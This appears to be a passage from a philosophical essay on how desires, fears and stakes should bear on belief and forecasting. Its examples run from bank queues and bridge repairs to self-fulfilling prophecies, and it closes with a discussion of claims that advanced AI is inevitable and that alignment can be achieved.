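Douglas similarly argues that values may help to decide how much evidence scientists should require, but may not replace evidence. "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument, as she wrote in her earlier paper. In practice, though, people can use a standard of proof to get the answer they want. Someone who hates the idea of a new vaccine can demand more evidence after every successful trial, without ever having to say that he has made up his mind. It would help to ask him before the next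 trial what result would satisfy him, and to check that a trial could produce it.

De Melo-Martín (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, reports that philosophers of science now accept that moral and political values can play unavoidable and even desirable roles in research. The remaining concerns she lists include distortion of the evidence and the worry that scientists may impose their values on other people. The pathologist who errs on the side of public health could be open-minded about dioxin and still raise the second concern, because she would be trading off health against industry on everyone's behalf.

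*Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* discusses Anna Alexandrova's idea that scientists often deal in "mixed" hypotheses, which are partly factual and partly evaluative, and defends a direct role for values in supporting the evaluative part. "Engineers can build a safe reactor" seems to be a mixed hypothesis, because people need values to decide what level of danger counts as safe. Once they have chosen a level, such as less than one serious accident in a million years of operation, their values can't help them find out whether engineers can achieve it.

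### Stakes and knowledge

Philosophers also disagree about whether the stakes affect what a person knows. In a well-known pair of cases, which Keith DeRose devised and Jason Stanley later adapted, someone drives past a bank on a Friday afternoon with a cheque to pay in. The queue is long, and she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the low-stakes case, it doesn't matter when she pays the cheque in, but in the high-stakes case, the money must be in her account by Monday to cover an important bill. Many people judge that she knows the bank will be open on Saturday in the low-stakes case but not in the high-stakes case, although she has the same evidence in both.

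Pragmatic encroachment is the view that such judgements can be correct, because whether someone knows something depends partly on what is at stake for her. Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have all defended versions of it. One argument is that people can rely on what they know when deciding what to do. The person in the high-stakes case can't sensibly rely on the bank being open, so she doesn't know that it will be.

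DeRose instead thinks that people apply a stricter standard for the word "know" when more is at stake. A third view is that she knows in both cases, but would be foolish not to join the queue when so much depends on it.

None of these views requires her credence to change. Suppose that in both cases she thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the bank will be closed. If finding it closed would be twice as bad as queueing needlessly, she should join the queue only if that chance is above a third, so she can drive home. If finding it closed would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent and she should queue. The change in the threshold explains why she should act differently, whether or not she also loses her knowledge.

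Some philosophers hold that the stakes also affect outright belief, by which they mean treating a question as settled. The driver in the high-stakes case might stop believing outright that the bank will be open and still give it a 97 per cent chance. An evidentialist could accept this by saying that the stakes determine how much evidence is enough. But the driver still has no reason to conclude that the bank will be closed. Pragmatic encroachment likewise doesn't justify inferring from the horror of an accident that it will happen, or that it can't. At most it gives a reason to leave the question open.

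This matters in arguments about dangerous technologies. Someone who says "You don't know that the reactor is safe" may accept an engineer's estimate that the chance of a meltdown is one in a million, and mean only that this isn't low enough to rely on. The remark may be mistaken for a challenge to the estimate.

### Should people give more heed to prophecies of doom?

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people should give more heed to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss when a technology is powerful enough to end human life or ruin the conditions for it. He thought people may sometimes gamble with what is their own, but never with the existence of humanity.

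As a guide to action, Jonas's rule often agrees with the threshold. Suppose a government has two advisers on a new technology, each with an even chance of being right. One predicts a benefit worth 10 and the other a disaster costing 1,000. The expected value of going ahead is 5 − 500 = −495, so the government should follow the pessimist, even though he is no more likely to be right. But if better evidence reduces the chance of disaster to one in 10,000, the expected value rises to about 9.9, and the government should go ahead. Someone who follows Jonas's rule without regard to probability would still refuse.

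The strict version resembles minimax, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities to the hypotheses. Under minimax, one chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. In Jeffrey's example, one policy has an expected loss of 7 if a hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false, while another has an expected loss of 4 if it is true and 2 if it is false. One would choose the second policy under minimax, because its worst expected loss is 4 rather than 7. But the first has the lower expected loss whenever the hypothesis has a probability below 0.4.

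Jeffrey calls minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism. It amounts to playing against an opponent who has chosen the worst possible odds for us. He compares it with the opposite rule of acting as if this were the best of all possible worlds. He says both rules assume "a great sensitivity on the part of Nature to human likes and dislikes". He admits that there must be conditions in which maximum caution is wise, but he could not say which.

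The case for such caution may be strongest when the loss would be enormous and nobody can estimate its probability. If needless caution does 10 units of harm and the disaster would do a billion, caution is warranted once the chance of disaster exceeds about one in a hundred million. The available evidence about an untried technology is unlikely to show whether the chance is above or below that figure, so the calculation gives little guidance.

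The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong forms of precaution because every option carries risks. A regulator who delays a new drug until she is sure it is safe may protect patients from its side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. If a rule bars her from any step that might do grave harm, she can neither approve the drug nor delay it. People who think the rule gives a clear answer have usually noticed only some of the risks.

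A government that underestimates the harm of a needless ban will set its threshold for banning too low. Suppose that failing to ban a harmful chemical would do 99 units of harm, and that a needless ban appears to do 1. The government should then ban the chemical if the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. But if the most likely substitute is dangerous too, a needless ban might actually do 33 units of harm, and the threshold would be 33 / (33 + 99), or 25 per cent.

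Sunstein's objection is less damaging to a rule that applies only to the very worst outcomes, and he accepts a limited principle of that kind for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Jonas could add that a society which gives up a benefit can usually have it later, whereas extinction is permanent. But sometimes either choice could lead to catastrophe. A ban on research with dangerous viruses might prevent a leak that starts a pandemic, or it might delay the vaccine that would have stopped a natural one. The rule "Heed the prophecy of doom" does not help a government choose between these risks.

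Jonas's rule is much harder to defend as a rule about what to believe, because the badness of a predicted outcome doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right. Believing the gloomier forecast can also lead to contradictions. If one prophet says that the world will freeze within a century and another says that it will burn, nobody can consistently think that each is probably right. A person who lets dread raise her credence also counts the stakes twice, because her threshold for acting already allows for them. If her evidence supports a credence of 0.5 per cent and her threshold is 1 per cent, she should not act, but she will if dread raises her credence to 3 per cent.

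The rule might still be useful as a correction. People sometimes fail to see a threat in front of them, as in the experiments with electric shocks, so they may give a warning less attention than it deserves. But the evidence on fear is too mixed to show how large a correction anyone needs, or even in which direction. It is safer to take "heed" to mean "investigate". The caretaker who smells gas has good reason to investigate even though he doubts there is a leak, and if the detector shows nothing, he can send the children back to their lessons.

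## When do people's desires and fears make an outcome more or less likely?

People's desires and fears can affect an outcome when people are able to act on them, as they often are outside the laboratory. If the people of a dry town want a reservoir badly enough, they may pay for one and build it. Wanting rain has no effect on the weather, just as nobody's wishes could affect the draw in the card experiments.

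The economist Ludwig von Mises drew a similar distinction in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. He wrote that nature takes its course whatever people expect, but that human affairs are different because people act on their expectations. The distinction depends on whether the people who have the desire or fear can do anything about the outcome, so it doesn't quite match the division between nature and society. A town that builds a levee, for example, changes where a river goes.

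### How desire raises the chance of success

Suppose researchers hope to develop a vaccine for a cattle disease within ten years. To use invented numbers, they have a 0.4 chance of success if they have plenty of money and staff, and a 0.1 chance if they have little of either. If many people want the vaccine, there is a 0.8 chance that somebody will pay for the large programme. If few people want it, that chance is only 0.2. Then:

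P(success | many want it) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(success | few want it) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

Someone who knows only that many people want the vaccine should therefore be about twice as confident that the research will succeed as they would be if few people wanted it. Public desire is evidence of success, just as heavy snow upstream is evidence of a coming flood.

Public eagerness is evidence that the vaccine will arrive, but not that it is more feasible. A serious attempt by the researchers has a 0.4 chance of success whether the public is eager or indifferent. Over a longer period, effort can also change feasibility, because a failed programme may leave better laboratory methods for the next one.

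A forecaster's own desire for a vaccine is almost no evidence that it will be developed, unless she runs a foundation that could pay for it. Other people's desire for the vaccine doesn't make it much more likely either if they are poor, or if each of them is waiting for someone else to pay.

### What desire adds once we know the effort

Now suppose that the government announces the large programme and hires the staff. The chance of success is 0.4, and learning how many farmers want the vaccine does not change it. Philosophers say that the effort "screens off" the desire, meaning that once we know about the effort, the desire gives us no further information about success. If the farmers are desperate but the laboratory has only two people, the chance is 0.1. An optimist who starts from 0.4 and raises it slightly because the vaccine would be so welcome has counted the desire twice.

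This works only if desire affects success through the effort we have measured, and a budget measures effort only roughly. It doesn't show whether staff work late or whether the government will keep paying after two failed trials. Strong public support may be some evidence of both until we can check them directly.

Wanting an outcome is not evidence that it will happen if physics forbids it. A machine that produces more energy than it consumes cannot work on any budget, so both of the sums above are zero.

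Often nobody knows whether an outcome is possible. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that no vaccine could ever work, and that if one could, a large programme would have a 0.4 chance of finding it within ten years and a small programme a 0.1 chance. If the large programme fails, the chance that a vaccine is possible drops to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 0.38. If the small programme fails, it drops only to about 0.47. So when people have badly wanted something for a long time and tried hard to get it without success, that is a reason to think it less feasible than something hardly anyone has attempted.

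### Warnings and prevention

Fear can work in the same way. Suppose an old bridge has a 0.3 chance of collapsing this winter if nobody repairs it and a 0.05 chance if the council does. The chance that the council will repair it is 0.9 if the townspeople are frightened and 0.2 if they are not. The overall chance of collapse is then 0.075 if they are frightened and 0.25 if they are not.

Locals' fear of their bridge can lead to repairs, but it is also a sign of danger, because they may have a good reason to be afraid, such as cracks in the supports. A visitor who knows only that they are afraid can't tell which matters more, so she shouldn't conclude that the bridge is safe. If she also knows what state the bridge was in and what the council did about it, she learns nothing more about its safety from their fear.

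A warning that leads to repairs often looks foolish afterwards. Von Mises observes that people frequently listen to soothsayers because they hope to avoid what is foretold, and that if they succeed, the forecast is wrong. Suppose the engineer says there is a 0.3 chance of collapse, the council repairs the bridge, and it is still standing in spring. Her critics may call her a scaremonger, but the bridge would probably have survived without repairs, so its survival is weak evidence about her judgement. The repair crew's report on the supports would be better evidence. If she had given both figures, 0.3 without repairs and 0.05 with them, the repairs would not have made her forecast wrong.

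Fear can also bring about what people fear. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. A handbook chapter, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), notes that he illustrated it with an invented story about a bank run. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and hurry to withdraw their money. The bank then fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once.

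The council and the depositors both act to avoid a loss, but the council strengthens the bridge, while each depositor protects his own savings in a way that weakens the bank. Two countries are more like the depositors when each fears that the other will build a terrible weapon first. If both start building it to be safe, their fear has made the weapon more likely.

### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

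People's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed mathematically that, under fairly general conditions, some public prediction will still prove correct after people have believed it and acted on it.

Suppose a company wants to build a railway, and investors put in more money the more confident they are that it will be finished. Let c be the public's confidence, and let the chance that the company finishes the railway be:

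chance = 0.2 + 0.6c

Suppose the chance of an outcome is 0.2 + 0.6c, where c is the public's confidence that it will happen. If a trusted forecaster announces 0.3 and everyone believes her, the chance becomes 0.38, so her forecast was too low. A forecast of 0.9 would be too high, because the chance would become 0.74. The forecast is correct only if c = 0.2 + 0.6c, which gives c = 0.5. More generally, if the chance changes smoothly with public confidence, its curve on a graph must meet the diagonal line where the two are equal, and a forecast at that point is correct.

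Honest forecasters and promoters have different reasons for choosing a figure. A promoter who announces a chance of 0.9 for the railway exaggerates, but he also raises its actual chance from 0.5 to 0.74. If the public later notices that he was too optimistic and lowers its confidence to 0.74, the actual chance falls to about 0.64, and it approaches 0.5 if people keep correcting themselves this way. Exaggeration can therefore help a project for a while, even though the exaggerated figure is never accurate.

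Even when warning of a disaster makes it less likely, there can be a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it. If the chance of a disaster is 0.8 − 0.6c, where c is the public's confidence that it will happen, and the public believes the forecast, then announcing 0.8 reduces the chance to 0.32, but announcing 0.5 makes it 0.5, as forecast. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, says that in most cases of self-defeating predictions there is at least one correct prediction. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about her record would still do better to announce 0.8, provided that people go on believing her.

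There may be no correct forecast if people's behaviour changes abruptly when the forecast reaches a certain level. Suppose the council repairs the bridge only when the forecast chance of collapse is at least 0.5, and that the chance is 0.1 with repairs and 0.9 without. Any forecast of 0.5 or more is then too high because it prompts the repairs, and any lower forecast is too low because the bridge goes unrepaired. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, similarly found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless it drew on a very narrow class of data.

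More than one forecast can be correct if people believe it. Suppose a railway company needs a minimum number of investors. If the public puts the chance of success below 0.5, too few people buy shares and the actual chance is 0.1. If the public puts it at 0.5 or more, enough people buy shares and the actual chance is 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would then both be correct if people believed them. An engineer could know everything about the route, the costs and how investors respond to confidence, and still not know which forecast to give. She would also need evidence about how confident investors are now, or about what is likely to change their minds.

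In this situation, the investors' preference for the railway can properly affect what happens. If they can agree to buy shares together, they can make the forecast of 0.9 true, and expecting it to be true is then no more wishful than expecting to keep an appointment. A small investor acting alone can't change the railway's chances. If everyone else's confidence is 0.1, the railway has a 0.1 chance however strongly she believes in it.

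### James's climber

Sometimes one person's confidence is enough to affect an outcome. William James imagines that he is climbing in the Alps and can escape from where he is only by a terrible leap. He has never tried such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can make it. If hope and confidence make him sure he will succeed, they will steady his feet. But if he is afraid, or has just read Clifford's essay and feels it would be sinful to act on an unverified assumption, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, jump in despair, and fall.

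This is a little unfair to Clifford, who thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities and would presumably have let James jump. Since staying on the ledge means death, James should jump even if his chance of success is 0.1. It is harder to say whether he should be sure he will succeed.

The answer depends on how his confidence affects his legs. If his chance of surviving is 0.2 + 0.6c, where c is his credence that he will survive, he is safest when he feels certain, but his chance is then only 0.8, so he is overconfident. The accurate credence is 0.5, which gives him only a 0.5 chance of surviving. Accuracy and survival conflict here much as accuracy and comfort did for the patient who wanted to believe he would recover. But if his chance is 0.9 whenever his credence is at least 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise, a credence of 0.9 is both accurate and best for him. An evidentialist would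 have little reason to object to that credence, but it is difficult to arrive at, because it is accurate only once he is confident, and before then the evidence supports a credence of 0.1 equally well.

Confidence won't help anyone jump a gap of thirty metres. A friend on a safe ledge who is sure James will make it doesn't help him either, unless the friend can encourage him. Similarly, someone who reads about fusion power and hopes for the best has little or no effect on whether it succeeds.

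### Resolving to do something difficult

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, discusses a smoker who decides to quit. The smoker throws away his cigarettes, tells his family that he won't smoke any more and moves his dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. He has also read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as 8 to 10, before they succeed, and he has no reason to think he is different. Believing that he won't smoke again therefore seems to go against the evidence, but Marušić thinks his decision isn't serious unless he believes it.

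Marušić concludes that the smoker should believe he will quit, as long as his decision is rational and quitting is up to him. An observer such as his doctor can only predict what he will do, but the smoker has to decide, by asking whether quitting is worthwhile. *A crisis of commitment* (2015), a short piece from Oxford University Press, puts the same view in terms of promises and resolutions. It allows that people should be mindful of failure and avoid temptation, but says they should not predict a good chance of failing or even plan for it.

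That seems too strict. A smoker who says "I've decided to quit, and it may well take me a few attempts" can be serious. Marušić considers the reply that such a person might still book a non-smoking table to improve his chances, and answers that if he expects to go on smoking, he should plan for that. But if he thinks his chance of quitting is 0.3 and the table would raise it to 0.35, he has a good reason to book it. He would also be unwise to cancel his next appointment at a stop-smoking clinic just because he has decided to quit.

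The statistic about repeated attempts is also less discouraging than it looks. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This is a rough guide, since the figures describe people who did eventually quit. But a person's evidence can support confidence that they will eventually succeed even when it doesn't support confidence in the next attempt. *The Promising Puzzle* holds that promising against the evidence is morally problematic, but it similarly argues that our evidence often supports believing we will do what many others have failed to do.

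### Grit and setbacks

A doctoral student gets a poor grade on a paper she worked hard on, misses several deadlines, and waits weeks for her advisers' comments. She wants the degree as much as ever but begins to doubt that she can get it. Morton and Paul (2019) argue in *Grit* that people in her position often give up because they lose confidence, not because they lack willpower. Her setbacks are evidence that she might fail, so it may seem that she can continue only through stubbornness or self-deception.

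Morton and Paul think that the evidence about a distant goal is usually inconclusive, and that equally rational people may require different amounts of it before they change their minds. Within that range, people may adopt whichever standard suits their aims. A student who is still choosing a subject can reasonably rule out English because of one disastrous grade. Once she has committed to physics, she should need much stronger evidence than one bad exam before she concludes that she isn't good enough.

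She should respond to the exam by changing how she studies and tracking her results. If they stay bad, she should at some point lower her confidence sharply. This doesn't help a man who has never run a mile in under ten minutes and has decided to become a world-class runner. He already had overwhelming evidence against it when he decided, and that evidence still counts.

On this account, desire affects the standard a person applies to new evidence, but isn't itself evidence that she will succeed. Morton and Paul doubt that believing in success is often sufficient to bring it about. The most direct causes of success are usually effort, practice and sacrifice, and an overconfident person may not notice that she needs them. So beyond a certain point, more confidence could make her less likely to succeed.

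They add that grit may be a bad policy for people with little money. A poor student who stays in a course and fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to keep responding to early signs of failure. This applies even if he is as confident as a rich student, because he would lose more by failing.

Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, replies that commitment can't be what makes grit rational. He compares a student who keeps sending papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine, supposing their odds are about the same. Both are committed and need protection from despair, but only the student seems rational. Marušić thinks this is because her efforts affect whether the journal accepts her paper, whereas the gambler can do nothing once the coin is in the slot. He adds that on Morton and Paul's view, evidence a person weighed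 before committing herself keeps its force, which has the awkward result that the less she thought about her chances beforehand, the more room she has to be gritty afterwards.

The gambler example shows that persistence makes sense only where effort can affect the outcome. Whether the student will keep trying is largely up to her, so she can reasonably settle it by making a decision. But whether trying will be enough is a question of feasibility, and each rejection is some evidence about it, however determined she is. Likewise, an engineer's decision to work on a fusion reactor for ten more years doesn't settle whether the design will work.

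### Is advanced AI inevitable?

The start-up Mechanize aims to automate all work. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, told the New York Times that it wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible" (The Algorithmic Bridge, *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*). In a later essay, *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation is coming whatever anyone does. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

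Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, without knowing of each other's work. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions, as the Aztecs and the Spanish did with irrigation, currency and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but attribute this to the availability of coal, oil and gas. They think attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it has no good substitute and brings a large and quick advantage, as nuclear weapons did.

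This argument links desire to success through effort, so it is not simply wishful. It is strongest on whether one company's choice makes much difference. Suppose ten companies are trying to build a system that can do any job, and each independently has a 0.3 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. If one company drops out, the chance is still about 0.96.

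But the companies' chances are probably not independent. If all ten depend on the same method and it has a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that any of them succeeds is close to 0.3. Examples such as aluminium smelting don't show how likely the method is to work, because they are all technologies that did work. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that a machine could in principle perform any task, we still don't know when one will, or whether current methods are enough. A law that bound every company would also affect all ten at once, which is why proposals to slow AI concern governments more than single firms. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit makes the related objection that, although humanity isn't a very coordinated agent at present, the essay ignores the possibility that it will become one.

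Luke Drago, who co-founded another technology company, disputes the history in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. People have also brought some technologies forward on purpose. Governments and investors supported renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States paid for a moon landing that no market would have financed. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators have electric motors instead of burning natural gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers.

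These cases count against the claim that everyone develops roughly the same technologies in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the claim about technologies with overwhelming advantages, but Drago objects that this claim is unfalsifiable. If people fail to develop a technology, defenders of the claim can say that its advantage was not decisive or that not enough time has passed. Barnett and colleagues say something like this about human cloning, which they think would take many decades to bring competitive benefits. Their explanation may be right, but a forecast with no date and no measure of advantage is very hard to test. A forecast such as "AI will do most office jobs by 2040, even if the largest economies tax it heavily" would be much easier to test.

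### Evidence of effort and attempts to create it

The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this invitation reveals why Mechanize calls full automation inevitable. AI companies are short of talented people, and he says Mechanize needs engineers to believe that automation is inevitable so that they will help bring it about. He adds that anyone who truly believed this would not need to do anything.

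That last point is overstated. Someone can think an outcome is inevitable and still work to bring it about sooner, and Barnett and colleagues say that automation could lead to cures that extend billions of lives. But the engineer's reason to join is then that an earlier date would be good, which Barnett and colleagues have to establish separately. If full automation would be bad, its inevitability would be no reason to speed it up.

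The statement that automation is inevitable is also weak evidence for the claim, because a company that needs engineers has a motive to say so whether or not it is true. If the company would say so with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, hearing it should multiply a reader's odds that the claim is true by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The essay's arguments may deserve more weight, but how much they deserve doesn't depend on whether the writer had something to gain.

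Money that a company has already committed is better evidence of effort, because it is expensive to fake. Drago says that Meta offered a single AI researcher a billion dollars, and reportedly had to add another five hundred million before he agreed. He also says that OpenAI began with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. If that is right, it is a clear case of people paying for work because they wanted it to succeed, before there was a profit to be made. Once a reader knows what companies are spending, whom they have hired and what their systems can do, knowing how eager the companies are adds little.

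Large offers to a few people also suggest that those people's choices matter. If enough of them join because they think the outcome is certain, their belief may help bring it about, as with the railway that needed a minimum number of investors. If they came to doubt it and went elsewhere, progress might be slower. Their confidence could change how hard people try without changing whether the method works.

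Spending can also mislead people who treat it as the opinion of well-informed investors. Investors may know something about the technology that outsiders don't, in which case their money is evidence of feasibility as well as effort. But if they invested because the founders told them success was inevitable, their confidence adds nothing to the founders' claim. It would help to know whether they tested the systems themselves before investing.

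## If an outcome must be secured or prevented, may we assume that it can be?

A lake has formed behind a wall of ice and gravel above a mountain village, and the wall may give way in spring. At a village meeting, a woman says that they owe it to their children to drain the lake, so nobody should say it is impossible. She is claiming that they can drain it because they must. Her determination may well make the others try harder, which could improve their chances, but that is not her claim.

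### Ought implies can

In full, her argument is:

1. We ought to drain the lake.
2. If we ought to do something, we can do it.
3. Therefore we can drain the lake.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The second premise is the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. But by the same principle, if the villagers can't drain the lake, they have no duty to drain it. An engineer who doubts that they can drain it therefore has as much reason to doubt that they ought to. If her credence that they can is 0.3, her credence that they have a duty to should be no higher.

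Before they ask an engineer, the villagers know only that it would be good to be rid of the lake. That doesn't imply that anyone can get rid of it. It would also have been good if nobody had ever died of smallpox, but nobody could have brought that about. The word "must" makes this easy to miss, because people use it both for what they have a duty to do and for what they can't bear to go without.

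The villagers probably do have a duty to find out whether they can drain the lake, and to try if there is a reasonable chance. To have that duty, they need only be able to investigate and to try. They may still fail, so they also have a reason to plan an evacuation. If they inferred from their duty that they would be able to drain the lake, they might not make that plan.

A claim about duty can be evidence of feasibility when the person making it has checked that the duty can be met. A judge who orders a factory to stop polluting a river within a year has presumably heard evidence that this is possible, so someone who knows only about the order can reasonably infer that the factory can comply. The judge could not use her own order as evidence in this way when deciding whether to issue it.

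Some philosophers reject the principle altogether. A man who has gambled away the money he owes can't repay it, yet many people would say he still ought to. If they are right, the second premise is false, and the woman's argument fails even if the villagers have a duty to drain the lake.

### Kant's argument for faith

Kant used a more careful version of this argument in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He held that morality commands us to promote the highest good, in which people are perfectly virtuous and happy in proportion to their virtue. If we ought to promote it, it must be possible. But nature doesn't reliably reward virtue, and people can't make it do so. Kant concluded that we have to assume there is a God who can. He called this assumption a matter of practical faith and did not claim to have proved that God exists.

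Kant's contemporary Thomas Wizenmann objected that needing something doesn't show that it exists. By the same reasoning, a man in love with a beauty he has only imagined might conclude that she exists somewhere. Kant agreed about needs that come from inclination, but replied that the need in his own argument comes from the moral law, which binds every rational being whatever they want. So Kant would not have defended someone who believes in a cure because they long for one.

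The main objection to Kant's argument is that we can have a duty to promote something that nobody can fully achieve. For example, a nurse can have a duty to reduce suffering on her ward even though nobody will ever abolish it. Kant's defenders reply that a person can't rationally pursue a goal she believes to be impossible. That seems right, but the nurse can aim to reduce suffering rather than end it. Even someone who aims at the whole of the highest good only has to think there is some chance of achieving it, and a credence of 0.05, which is much weaker than faith, would be enough.

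Kant saw that his argument could also be reversed. If the highest good were impossible, he wrote, the moral law that commands us to promote it would have to be false. This didn't trouble him, because he was certain of the moral law. The villagers can't be nearly as certain that they have a duty to drain the lake.

### "Infeasible" as an excuse

People who would rather not perform a duty can use the same principle to escape it, by saying that they can't. The American philosopher David Estlund, who defends demanding theories of justice in *Utopophobia* (2020), considers a man who dumps his rubbish by the road and pleads that he can't bring himself to be less selfish. Estlund doesn't accept this as an excuse, even if most people are just as selfish. He points out that a lecturer is able to dance like a chicken in front of his class, although he almost certainly never will. Likewise, a theory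 of justice may require something that people are able to do but won't.

Estlund's argument is about what people owe, but others still have to plan for what selfish people will do. A council that expects residents to dump rubbish should pay someone to collect it, even if the residents have little excuse.

The excuse that something can't be done is harder to judge when each party points to the other. Suppose two companies are overfishing a bay. Each says that it can't save the fish, because if it stopped, the other would catch them instead. Each is right about what it can do alone. But they could save the fish together, and only their unwillingness prevents it. A reporter who calls saving the fish "infeasible" overlooks this joint option.

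### Accepting something without believing it

People can act on a hopeful assumption without believing it. In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes someone planning a building project who has a range of estimates for each cost. To be sure of having enough money, he plans as though everything will cost the top figure. If he were betting on the total, he would use a lower figure. He accepts the top figures for budgeting but doesn't believe them.

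The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He took belief to be an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance to be a voluntary policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, even if she feels that he did it.

This can help the patient who had a 20 per cent chance of recovery and wished he could believe it was 80. When he decides whether to keep up his exercises, he can accept that he will recover, and he can go back to 20 per cent when he decides whether to visit his brother now or later. But accepting a premise means ignoring the chance that it is false, so he has to know in which decisions that chance matters.

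### Planning for the cases in which one's action matters

Suppose a mountain-rescue team thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a missing hiker is alive. A search tonight is worth 100 on some scale if he is alive and nothing if he is dead. The team could instead spend the night on repairs that are worth 5 either way. The expected value of the search is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the team should go. It would make the same choice if it assumed that he was alive and compared 100 with 5. The assumption does no harm here, because if he is dead the team has lost only a night of repairs.

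Now suppose there is a danger of avalanches, so that a search costs 20 if the hiker is dead. (The figure of 100 already allows for the danger if he is alive.) The expected value of the search is then:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−20) = −8

The repairs are now the better choice. But a team that assumed he was alive would still compare 100 with 5 and set out, because the loss of 20 occurs only if he is dead, a possibility it has decided to ignore. With these figures, the search is worthwhile only if the chance that he is alive is above about 0.21.

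We should plan for the cases in which our actions matter, and people sometimes use this advice to defend hopeful assumptions. But an action can also matter in a hopeless case, by making it worse. A team searching for a missing hiker can leave the possibility that the hiker is dead out of its planning only if all its options would turn out about equally well in that case.

### Can developers make advanced AI reliable?

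Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the argument was serious. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises his view as being that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work, and that people should therefore do whatever most improves the log odds of survival.

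Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so every doubling of the odds adds the same amount. Raising the odds of survival from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 adds as much as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1, but it increases the chance of survival by only about a tenth of a percentage point, instead of 17 points. Work that barely changes the chance of survival can therefore still look like progress in log odds. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* presents the post as a remedy for the common failing of doing nothing when one sees no decent chance of success.

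Yudkowsky argues against assuming success. He imagines a reader with a clever scheme who wants to act as though it will work, because if it can't, everyone will die anyway. One of his objections is that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they decide they may as well assume it is false too. If each assumption has an independent 0.5 chance of being true, someone who has made five of them is planning for a situation that has about a 0.03 chance of being real. Yudkowsky also thinks that if an unexpected opportunity comes, the people who can use it will be those who have kept their attention on the real situation.

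The reply to his post takes its title from card games, in which an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who needs the queen of hearts should play as though she will draw it, because without it she loses whatever she does. The comparison works for AI only if every failure is equally bad, and a failed scheme might use up money and trust that another scheme needed, or produce a dangerous system sooner.

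The harm from wrongly assuming that alignment is possible depends on the decision. A researcher who spends five years on the problem loses those years if it has no solution. A company that builds a very powerful system on the same assumption could do enormous harm, which it could have avoided by not building the system. Suppose the system would be worth 100 units if alignment works and would do 10,000 units of damage if it doesn't. Even with a 0.9 chance that alignment works, the expected value of building it is 90 − 1,000 = −910. The researcher can reasonably proceed even if the chance is much lower.

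Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI can be built safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. He writes that with the right choices, "we can make [the risks] very small". Choices surely affect the risk, but this doesn't show that any available choice would make it small. A surgeon's care affects the risk of an operation, but some operations are dangerous even when the best surgeons perform them.

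Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be, or why he expects to find out if he is wrong. The promise protects people only if Anthropic would notice such a mistake in time, and a company whose business depends on building AI has a strong motive to overlook it.

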